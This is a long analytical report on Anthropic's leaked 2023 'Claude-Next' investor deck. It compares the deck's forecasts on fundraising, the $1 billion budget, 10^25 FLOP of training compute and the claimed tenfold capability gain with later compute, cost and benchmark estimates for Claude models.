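# Anthropic's 2023 "Claude-Next" investor deck: its cost, compute and competition forecasts against what happened

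## The investor deck and how its contents became known

In the first week of April 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on an investor deck (slides a company shows to potential investors) from Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco. Anthropic wanted money for a new AI model with the working title Claude-Next. It expected to spend about $1 billion over 18 months, train the model with roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations, and produce a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. It also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch. These forecasts include numbers and dates, and as of December 2026 the dates have arrived, so each forecast can be checked.

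### Anthropic in early 2023

Anthropic was then about two years old. *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next*, by the AI commentator Thompson (2023), lists seven founders, all former staff of OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT. Five of them had co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, became Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela became its president.

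Accounts of why they left vary a little. The technology news site VentureBeat cited differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic itself later sought up to five times the sum that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

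Anthropic's early fundraising looked more like that of a research institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million Series A funding round that Anthropic (2021) announced in May of that year. Dario Amodei said at the time that the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". Less than a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million Series B. Anthropic, which then had around 40 staff, named his associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors. VentureBeat reported that most of the money came from the FTX circle. By April 2023 FTX was bankrupt, and there were questions about whether a court could claw the money back.

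Google was the next large backer. It invested $300 million at the end of 2022, which went unreported at the time, according to Confino (2023) in *The buzzy AI startup just got up to $4 billion in funding*. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, reports that the Financial Times put Google's stake at roughly 10% and the New York Times put Anthropic's possible valuation at about $5 billion. The notice that Anthropic (2023) published on 3 February mentions a cloud partnership but not the investment. Google Cloud (2023) said it intended to build large clusters of GPUs and TPUs, on which Anthropic planned to train and run its models. GPUs are chips that do many simple calculations at once, and TPUs are Google's own chips for the same kind of work.

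The three sums bring Anthropic's total fundraising to almost exactly $1 billion by the time TechCrunch saw the deck. The company was therefore proposing to spend, in a year and a half, about as much as it had raised since its founding. OpenAI had more funding. Mollman counts $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, another $2 billion in 2021 and a commitment of $10 billion more in January 2023.

Anthropic also had very little on the market. Thompson dates the first internal version of Claude, its AI assistant, to August 2022. Anthropic began a limited test in January 2023 and released Claude more widely on 14 March, with the announcement *Introducing Claude* (2023). The release included a full model and a cheaper, faster one called Claude Instant. Businesses had to request access, and early customers included the note-taking company Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI also released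 GPT-4, its strongest model to that point, on 14 March.

### What Anthropic told investors

The deck was for Anthropic's Series C, the round after the one Bankman-Fried led. Sullivan, in *Anthropic pulls in another $450 million to build safe AI*, describes it as a Series C pitch deck that TechCrunch had seen, and adds that Anthropic wanted to sell businesses access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's software call the model. Several others summarised TechCrunch's article when it appeared, including The Neuron, a daily AI newsletter, in *Anthropic wants how much $$!?*. Together, these accounts make six claims.

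| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Who relays it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | Up to $5 billion over two years | VentureBeat, Sullivan |
| Spending | $1 billion over 18 months | Thompson, The Neuron |
| Capability | Ten times the most powerful AI of the day | Thompson, The Neuron |
| Training compute | On the order of 10^25 FLOP | Thompson |
| Markets | Over a dozen major industries | VentureBeat; Sullivan has "a dozen" |
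| Competition | Makers of the best 2025/26 models "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" | Thompson |

Just before the warning about 2025/26, Anthropic wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". The lead was supposed to matter because of what the models could do by then.

The compute figure needs some unpacking. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means running text through the model and nudging the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the text a little better. All of this is arithmetic. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the training compute of a model is the total number of such steps that went into it. (Engineers use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS, for the speed of a chip in operations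 per second. Here FLOP is always a total.) A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP.

A chip that completes 10^15 operations per second without pause would take a little over 300 years to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. Chips in early 2023 were slower than this in practice, so a run of that size would have taken weeks or months on a very large cluster. This fits the phrase "tens of thousands of GPUs," which Thompson reproduces from TechCrunch's account of the deck.

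Training compute usually refers to the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, as well as salaries, data and the cost of serving customers. As Thompson relays the claim, building the model would "require a billion dollars in spending" over 18 months. That could mean the cost of the final run, the cost of the whole project, or most of the company's expected spending in that period. The final run is the least likely reading, since a single run does not take 18 months, but the wording is ambiguous.

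A company raising a Series C usually has a product but not yet the revenue to pay for its plans, so its deck has to persuade investors to believe its forecasts of costs and returns. The same slide is both a plan and a sales argument. Anthropic had more reason to exaggerate some of the six claims than others.

The compute estimate is probably the most trustworthy. Anthropic had little reason to inflate it, since few investors would have been put off by a figure half as large as 10^25. The team also knew the subject well. The company's Series A notice lists scaling laws, the study of how models improve with more compute and data, among the team's earlier research. "Ten times more capable" is looser, because none of the accounts gives a unit for capability, which makes the claim hard to prove wrong. Anthropic's incentives were mixed on the cost estimate. A company seeking up to $5 billion has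 reason to make the cost of entering the field look high, but it also has to budget, and investors can later hold it to the figure.

Anthropic had the strongest incentive to include the warning about 2025/26, because if it was true, an investor who waited for a later round would have missed the only one that mattered. Its appearance in an investor deck is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had good grounds for it. Anthropic may still have been sincere, since people who believed the warning would have made the same pitch.

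### How far the evidence reaches

Everything in the table comes from one TechCrunch article. VentureBeat wrote that TechCrunch "said it gained access to Anthropic company documents", and the other accounts rely on the same report, so their agreement shows only that they mostly copied it accurately. One exception is The Neuron, which spreads the $5 billion over two to three years, while the TechCrunch sentence quoted by VentureBeat gives two. No outlet appears to have published the slides.

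In the passages that Thompson reproduces, the warning about 2025/26 and the line about automating the economy appear in quotation marks as the deck's own text. The numbers are easier to test but less well attested, because the $1 billion, the factor of ten and the 10^25 FLOP are public only in TechCrunch's paraphrase. The paraphrase also includes a remark that 10^25 was several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest models of the time, which may well be the journalists' own addition.

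Anthropic seems to have neither confirmed nor disputed any of the deck's reported contents. VentureBeat's article carries no comment from the company. When the round closed in May 2023 at $450 million, Anthropic named its investors and spoke of products and safety research, but did not mention Claude-Next or any compute target. Private companies can be expected to stay silent about leaked fundraising documents, so little can be inferred from this. Unlike the deck, which was written for a few readers in private, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a signed, public document, which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public.

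The date of the deck is also uncertain, though one line narrows it down. Anthropic told investors that it had concentrated on research for its first year and a half but was now "convinced of the necessity of commercialization", to which it had fully committed "in September". An editor added the year 2022 in square brackets, which must be right because Anthropic began in early 2021 and a year and a half later is the middle of 2022. The deck therefore dates from between September 2022 and the start of April 2023.

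GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, near the end of that range. Anthropic more likely than not drafted the slides before then, because most of the possible dates fall earlier, but companies revise their decks while raising money, and TechCrunch may have seen a late version. Two of the forecasts depend on when the deck was written. "Ten times more capable" than today's best AI is much harder to reach if that AI is GPT-4. The 18 months would have ended in spring 2024 if Anthropic was counting from autumn 2022, or in October 2024 if it was counting from the week of the article.

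A different Anthropic deck, not the one TechCrunch described, has since caused confusion. *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked* (Dominguez, 2026) circulated ten slides from the earlier $580 million Series B, and *Here Is the Deck* (Dominguez, 2026) circulated them again that July. Dominguez dates the slides to late 2022 and says Anthropic then had 100 employees and no Claude. This account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own announcement of the completed round, which came out in spring 2022 and gives a staff of about 40, or with Thompson's date of August 2022 for the first trained Claude.

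### The first reactions

Some readers who worried about AI risk objected that Anthropic was joining a race. VentureBeat, writing the day after TechCrunch, instead said the news might shock anyone who still knew Anthropic as a safety and research company, although it noted that Dario Amodei had talked about commercial opportunities as early as 2021. It also described the plan as part of a pattern that others had called "industrial capture", in which a few people and companies hold most of the resources and knowledge in AI and will therefore decide how it affects everyone else.

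Recent reporting supported this argument. That same morning the New York Times had reported an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, argued that the first company to bring out a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". The Information had reported that the big cloud providers were rationing their specialised computers and that start-ups could not find enough of them. OpenAI had access to Microsoft's computers and Anthropic to Google's. Schillace's argument was similar to Anthropic's, but he meant being first to market, where habit and distribution favour the early product, while Anthropic meant having the best model at a particular time, which a latecomer with enough money could in principle still achieve. The shortage of computers supports Anthropic's version better, because it would have kept most latecomers from trying.

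Open-source developers, who publish their software and models for others to use and change, disagreed, and VentureBeat reported their views. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, said that AI would be decades behind without openly published research and free software libraries. Hugging Face had just held a meetup in San Francisco that drew about 5,000 people. The researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote that after GPT-4, whose workings OpenAI did not disclose, "open source got a second wind", and in March alone there had been several new releases, including Alpaca, from Stanford, and Vicuna, from a group of universities, both smaller and cheaper than the big laboratories' models.

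This only partly answers Anthropic's plan. Delangue was right about where the field's ideas came from, but a developer with access to those ideas would still have to fund a $1 billion project. Alpaca and Vicuna both started from LLaMA, which Meta had already trained at its own expense, so they were evidence that small teams could adapt a large model cheaply once a rich company had released it. VentureBeat sided with the big laboratories and pointed out that Stability AI, one of the best-funded companies in open source, had by then spent much of the $100 million it raised in late 2022.

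## The planned model: ten times more capable on about 10^25 operations

The 10^25 operations Anthropic planned to use was a lot of compute for one model in early 2023. It was about three times the roughly 3×10^24 that Google had used for Minerva, a mathematics model from June 2022, but probably only about half of what OpenAI had already used for GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing goes into AI models, estimates it at 2.1×10^25 operations from the hardware and the length of the training run.

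TechCrunch described 10^25 operations as several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the biggest models of the time, which would put those models at 10^23 operations or less. GPT-3 had already passed that in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3×10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb. Readers who followed the field caught the mistake at once and pointed to GPT-4 and Minerva. The mistake made Anthropic seem to be trying to leap far ahead of OpenAI, when it was trying to catch up on scale.

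### How half of GPT-4's compute could give a tenfold gain

The correction makes the capability claim harder to understand. If the most powerful AI at the time was GPT-4, Anthropic expected to build a model ten times as capable with half the compute. None of the accounts of the deck explains how, so any explanation has to be inferred.

Anthropic may have meant effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains since some reference date. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei calls these gains "compute multipliers". If a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, a new method with a 2x multiplier can get the same 40% for $5 million, or a better model for $10 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and very occasionally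 one of about 10x.

Amodei guesses that the multipliers compound to about 4x a year, which is 4^1.5 = 8x over 18 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms give about 6x a year, or nearly 15x over 18 months. The planned tenfold gain falls between the two. But these factors apply to a run as large as GPT-4's, and Anthropic was planning a run half that size, so the gain over GPT-4 would be somewhere between four and seven times.

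Both rates also date from 2025, and Anthropic may have been less optimistic when it wrote the slides. The published estimate at the time, from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, was 1.68x a year, or only 2.2x over 18 months. Amodei's later figure also seems to include better hardware. That makes each operation cheaper, but it doesn't improve a model trained on a fixed number of operations.

The arithmetic works better if Anthropic was comparing Claude-Next with a model older than GPT-4. It probably drafted the deck before OpenAI released GPT-4, when outsiders knew neither how good the model was nor how much compute it had taken. 10^25 operations is a little over three times the compute used for Minerva. Multiplying that by the 2.2x from the 2020 paper gives about seven, and a slightly faster rate of progress would make it ten. This is probably the best explanation because it uses only numbers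 that Anthropic had in 2022.

Rounding could also account for a good part of the gap. "On the order of 10^25" covers about 3×10^24 to 3×10^25. At the top of that range, the run would have been 1.4 times as large as GPT-4's, and multiplying that by Amodei's 8x would give a gain of about 11x over GPT-4. The "ten times" figure may also be rounded.

TechCrunch may also have misreported the figure, though this seems unlikely. Its journalists had misjudged the scale of existing models, so they could have copied an exponent wrongly too, and 10^26 operations would easily explain a tenfold gain over GPT-4. But the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Anthropic would have had to plan a run of that size at least two years earlier, with much less money than its main rival.

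### Measuring "ten times more capable"

Even with the right reference model, the claim needs a unit of capability, and nobody has agreed on one. In a hypothetical example from Amodei, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. The $100 million model could be called three times as capable as the $1 million model, because it solves three times as many tasks, or a hundred times as capable, because it cost a hundred times as much. Test scores also stop at 100%, so no model can score ten times higher than one that already scores above 10%.

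The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the ceiling by combining many tests into one scale. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who model the score of each AI model on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and it equals 50% where C and D are equal. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

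However, only the difference between C and D affects the score. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. One model can therefore be eight points ahead of another, but "ten times as capable" has no meaning on this scale.

Task length does have a true zero. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at some fixed success rate, usually half. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with the relation

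time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

which gives minutes. A tenfold longer horizon therefore takes a gain of about 0.62 in C.

The table applies this formula to GPT-4 and the main Claude models, next to their scores on the ECI as Epoch AI publishes it.

| Model | Release | ECI | C | Implied time horizon | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 1 |
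| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | 1.40 | 2 minutes | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 126.5 | 1.67 | 5 minutes | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.81 | 8 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 9.8 |

If the 18 months ended in spring 2024, Anthropic had only just matched GPT-4. If they ended in October 2024, the latest plausible date, its best model was eight points ahead of GPT-4 on the ECI, about a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That lead is uncertain, because Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models (121 to 130 and 130 to 139) meet at 130. It was also no larger than the field's normal pace would produce, since the best models without special training in step-by-step reasoning were gaining about six points a year.

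The length of tasks Claude could complete had grown fourfold by the October 2024 deadline, and it reached tenfold four months later with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These lengths are implied by the formula, and testing a model directly could give a rather different number, but growth at the deadline was clearly well short of tenfold.

Anthropic's forecast looks better when measured by effective compute, which multiplies training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, was trained with 3.6×10^25 FLOP, 1.7 times as much as GPT-4. If efficiency improved 4x a year, it rose 5.7 times over those 15 months, giving Sonnet about ten times GPT-4's effective compute. That multiple depends heavily on the assumed rate, falling to about three at 1.68x a year and rising to sixteen at 6x. Epoch also inferred Sonnet's training compute partly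 from its benchmark scores, so the calculation is not an independent check.

### What changed between Claude 3.5 and 3.7

More than half of the tenfold gain in task length, measured on a logarithmic scale, came after June 2024, and that part did not come from a better pretrained model. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to good results.

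Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, released the company's loss figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories slow down together by agreeing on limits to pretraining loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the loss as 0.313 for Claude 1 and 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus. It gives the same loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (informally Claude 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

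Although the loss did not change, the three Sonnets scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many private benchmarks to the public index, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, although they happen to differ by less than two points for these three models. OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but AECI scores of 127, 142.5 and 149, while GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

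Reinforcement learning was cheap at first. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on it and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains". Anthropic could therefore go from twice GPT-4's task length to ten times with very little growth in total training compute. The 2023 forecast of a tenfold gain at GPT-4's scale looked odd at the time, but something close to it had happened by early 2025.

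### How much compute Claude has used

Anthropic does not publish the training compute of individual models, so the only evidence is outside estimates and a few remarks from the company. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that reached 10^25 FLOP. Claude 2, released in July 2023, is not among them. The first Claude model on the list is Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6×10^25 FLOP.

Epoch estimated the Opus figure from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put Opus between 7×10^24 and 3.5×10^25, which is still on the order of 10^25. Anthropic released Opus in early 2024, within 18 months of even the earliest possible date for the deck. The compute forecast was therefore right, and Opus is the closest match to the planned Claude-Next in both size and timing.

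Training compute grew slowly in later models. Epoch estimates 3.4×10^25 operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5×10^25 for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Willison (2025), a widely read AI blogger, reproduced a statement that Anthropic had said 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. Claude Opus 4 may have been the first of those, since Epoch's speculative estimate for it is 1.5×10^26, with a range from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

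On the day of Kaplan's article, his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish said the total includes reinforcement learning. Most Claude models of 2026 thus used less than ten times the compute Anthropic had planned for Claude-Next more than three years earlier, although many observers had assumed that the growth in compute had continued.

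Outside guesses had been much higher. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of unreleased models, had guessed about 3×10^26 for the Opus 4 series. In a reply to backslashN, he said he now thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, used less than 10^26.

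"Most" allows for exceptions, which Nesov suggests are Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. His working figure for Fable 5 is 3×10^26 operations. If he is right, the disclosure is less surprising than it first appears, because a company that releases several mid-sized models for each very large one can truthfully say that most of its models are below the threshold.

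It is still unclear how much of the 2026 improvement in pretraining loss came from more compute, because better methods also lower loss. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. OpenAI's loss began falling faster at about the same time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that it had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, but the lowest losses among Anthropic's released models belong to Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which are among the likely exceptions.

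Compute is still important to Anthropic. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments and producing synthetic training data use large amounts that aren't counted in the total for a single model.

### 10^25 as a legal threshold

The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, uses the same figure as Anthropic's deck. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer has extra duties. Negotiators needed a simple way to identify the most powerful general-purpose models, and a developer can calculate training compute before testing a model. Only a handful of models, including GPT-4, had used that much compute at the time. The law and the deck most likely share the figure because both aimed at GPT-4's scale.

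Many more models now exceed the 10^25 threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 will do so by the end of 2028. American rules have mostly used 10^26. The federal AI Diffusion Framework, which dealt with exports, used that threshold, and so do two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models from 2026 fall below 10^26.

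Anthropic had by then already proposed a lower threshold. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would place duties on companies that develop models with more than 10^25 training FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks objected that 10^25 is about a hundred times too low and would burden smaller developers. Small companies would meet neither the income nor the spending test, which removes much of the second objection. As for the first, his comparison with 10^27 does not fit most of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also concedes in the framework that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on what models can do.

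## What the billion dollars could buy, and what Anthropic spent

At early-2023 prices, the compute for a training run of 10^25 operations cost around $40 million, about 4% of the $1 billion Anthropic expected to spend, so most of the billion must have been for other things.

### From operations to dollars

AI companies mostly rent their chips, so the cost of a run depends on how many hours of chip time it needs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the calculation as

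cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can complete per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

In early 2023, most laboratories had Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, an A100 completes about 4.5×10^17 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 22 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $2 per chip-hour, that costs $33 million to $45 million. Ten thousand A100s would need about three months.

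Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark did the same calculation in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* in March 2024 and got a much lower figure. He wanted to know how much a developer could spend before reaching the thresholds in European and American rules. He used Nvidia's newer H100 at 2,000 trillion operations per second, 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, which gives 3.47 million chip-hours and a cost of $6.94 million. He then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to get $10.4 million, because training runs rarely go smoothly.

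The table compares these estimates with three others, all before any allowance for failures.

| Chip and number format | Utilisation | Price per hour | Chip-hours | Cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 40% | $1.50–2 | 22 million | $33–45 million |
| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 60% | $0.80 | 15 million | $12 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2 | 7 million | $14 million |
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 40% | $2 | 3.5 million | $7 million |
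| H800, 16-bit (Denain and Wu's ranges) | 15–35% | $1.50–3 | 8–19 million | $12–56 million |

At the same utilisation and price, Clark's H100 run costs less than a sixth as much as the A100 run. The newer chip is about three times as fast, which accounts for roughly 60% of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from Clark's assumption that the developer stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles the chip's speed but makes training harder to keep stable. He cited the start-up Inflection as a company that did this, but the assumption was probably optimistic for most developers. Denain and Wu looked at Chinese models from late 2024 and 2025 and found only one that was trained in 8-bit precision.

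Utilisation and price matter almost as much. In his A100 case, Clark assumed 60% utilisation, based on anecdote, and $0.80 an hour. Those two changes alone cut the cost from at least $33 million to $12 million. Google claimed only about 46% utilisation for PaLM, one of its large models, so 40% seems a safer guess. Denain and Wu use an even lower figure for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections between chips.

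So a run of the planned size would have cost roughly 1% to 5% of the $1 billion. Clark's allowance for failures would raise the A100 estimate to $50 million to $67 million, or 5% to 7%.

At A100 prices, $1 billion would have bought between 2×10^26 and 3×10^26 operations, more than twenty times what Anthropic said it needed. So the $1 billion can't have been the price of the final training run alone, unless one of the two figures in TechCrunch's report is badly wrong.

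### What the rest was for

Much of the money would probably have gone to the "tens of thousands of GPUs" in TechCrunch's account. Renting 20,000 A100s for 18 months at $1.50 to $2 an hour costs $390 million to $530 million, and renting 40,000 would cost nearly the whole billion. But 20,000 chips could finish the planned run in 46 days, about a twelfth of the 18 months. None of the accounts describes how Anthropic meant to pay for its chips. Cloud providers were rationing them, however, so renting chips for six weeks and hoping to find more later would have been risky.

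For the other sixteen months or so, the researchers would have plenty of uses for the chips. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI companies have many more chips than they need for their headline models. They use the rest to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to train larger models that are not ready yet or that took more than one try.

Amodei's example was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had reported a training cost of about $6 million for its V3 model. DeepSeek reportedly also had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a company can use its chips for several years and many models. Still, setting DeepSeek's $6 million against the billions American companies were spending compared the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies, and Anthropic's deck is easy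 to misread in the same way.

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI split its compute spending in 2024. Epoch used reports of documents that OpenAI shared with investors, according to which the company spent about $5 billion that year on research and development (R&D) compute and $1.8 billion on inference, meaning running the models for users. Epoch then estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the R&D compute spending. That period starts one quarter after the calendar year does because models come out some time after they are trained. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release.

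The estimate is rough, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and so include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The largest run, for GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, but the extremes give a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion.

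Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of the actual computing was probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

If Anthropic's planned run, at $33 million to $45 million, made up a similar share of its R&D compute, all its R&D compute would have cost between $150 million and $470 million. That would have left at least half of the $1 billion for salaries, data, serving customers and any other models Anthropic wanted to train. This is a plausible budget for a company of its size, so the $1 billion is best read as company-wide spending.

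### What individual Claude models cost

Anthropic has given rough training costs for two models. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to train it. Anthropic also said, in a statement that Willison published, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Those costs agree fairly well with outside estimates of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6×10^25 operations, which would cost about $50 million on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or about $25 million in 8-bit. On A100s it would have cost at least $120 million, more than "a few" tens of millions. This is only a loose check, because Anthropic has also trained on chips from Google and Amazon.

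Anthropic has not published a cost for Claude 3 Opus, the model closest to the planned Claude-Next. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.6×10^25 operations, in which case the final run would have cost between $20 million and $70 million.

Amodei expected costs to rise much faster than this. In interviews in 2024, he said some models then in training cost about $1 billion, and runs of $10 billion and even $100 billion could follow by 2027. The best candidate for a $1 billion model is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI was training at about that time, though it probably cost less than $500 million. Anthropic's own releases cost less than $100 million each.

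In January 2025 Amodei again predicted that American and Chinese companies would soon train "multi-billion dollar models". He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

No laboratory appears to have published the cost of a single training run from 2026. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which allows a rough upper estimate for those models. On H100s with 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip per hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Reinforcement learning would make this more expensive, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for that stage in their main text. At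 10% utilisation for the whole run, the same operations would cost about $560 million.

So most Claude models from 2026 probably cost well under $1 billion each, though the largest may have cost more. Nesov's guess of 3×10^26 operations for Fable 5 implies a cost of $420 million at the higher utilisation and $1.7 billion at the lower. Anthropic may therefore have done Amodei's $1 billion run by now, but a $10 billion run looks very unlikely.

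### Money raised and spent after the deck

Anthropic's fundraising went better than planned. It raised $450 million in May 2023, a small part of its target of up to $5 billion, but Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion, and Google committed up to $2 billion a month later. Amazon had paid its $4 billion by the end of March 2024, which brought Anthropic to roughly $5 billion in half the planned time. Amazon promised another $4 billion in November 2024, and a round in March 2025 raised $3.5 billion. These deals total about $14 billion within two years of TechCrunch's article, nearly three times the target. Amazon and Google also rent computers to Anthropic, so some of their money presumably came back to them as cloud revenue.

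How closely Anthropic kept to its spending forecast depends on when the 18 months began. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023. The 2024 figure comes indirectly from Anthropic's draft prospectus for its public share sale, which Reuters reported on in September 2026. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), the draft showed $7.33 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024.

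If the 18 months ran from April 2023 to the start of October 2024, and Anthropic spent evenly within each year, its compute bill for the period was about $2.2 billion. But spending was growing quickly, so more of each year's bill fell in the later months. Allowing for this lowers the total to about $1.8 billion.

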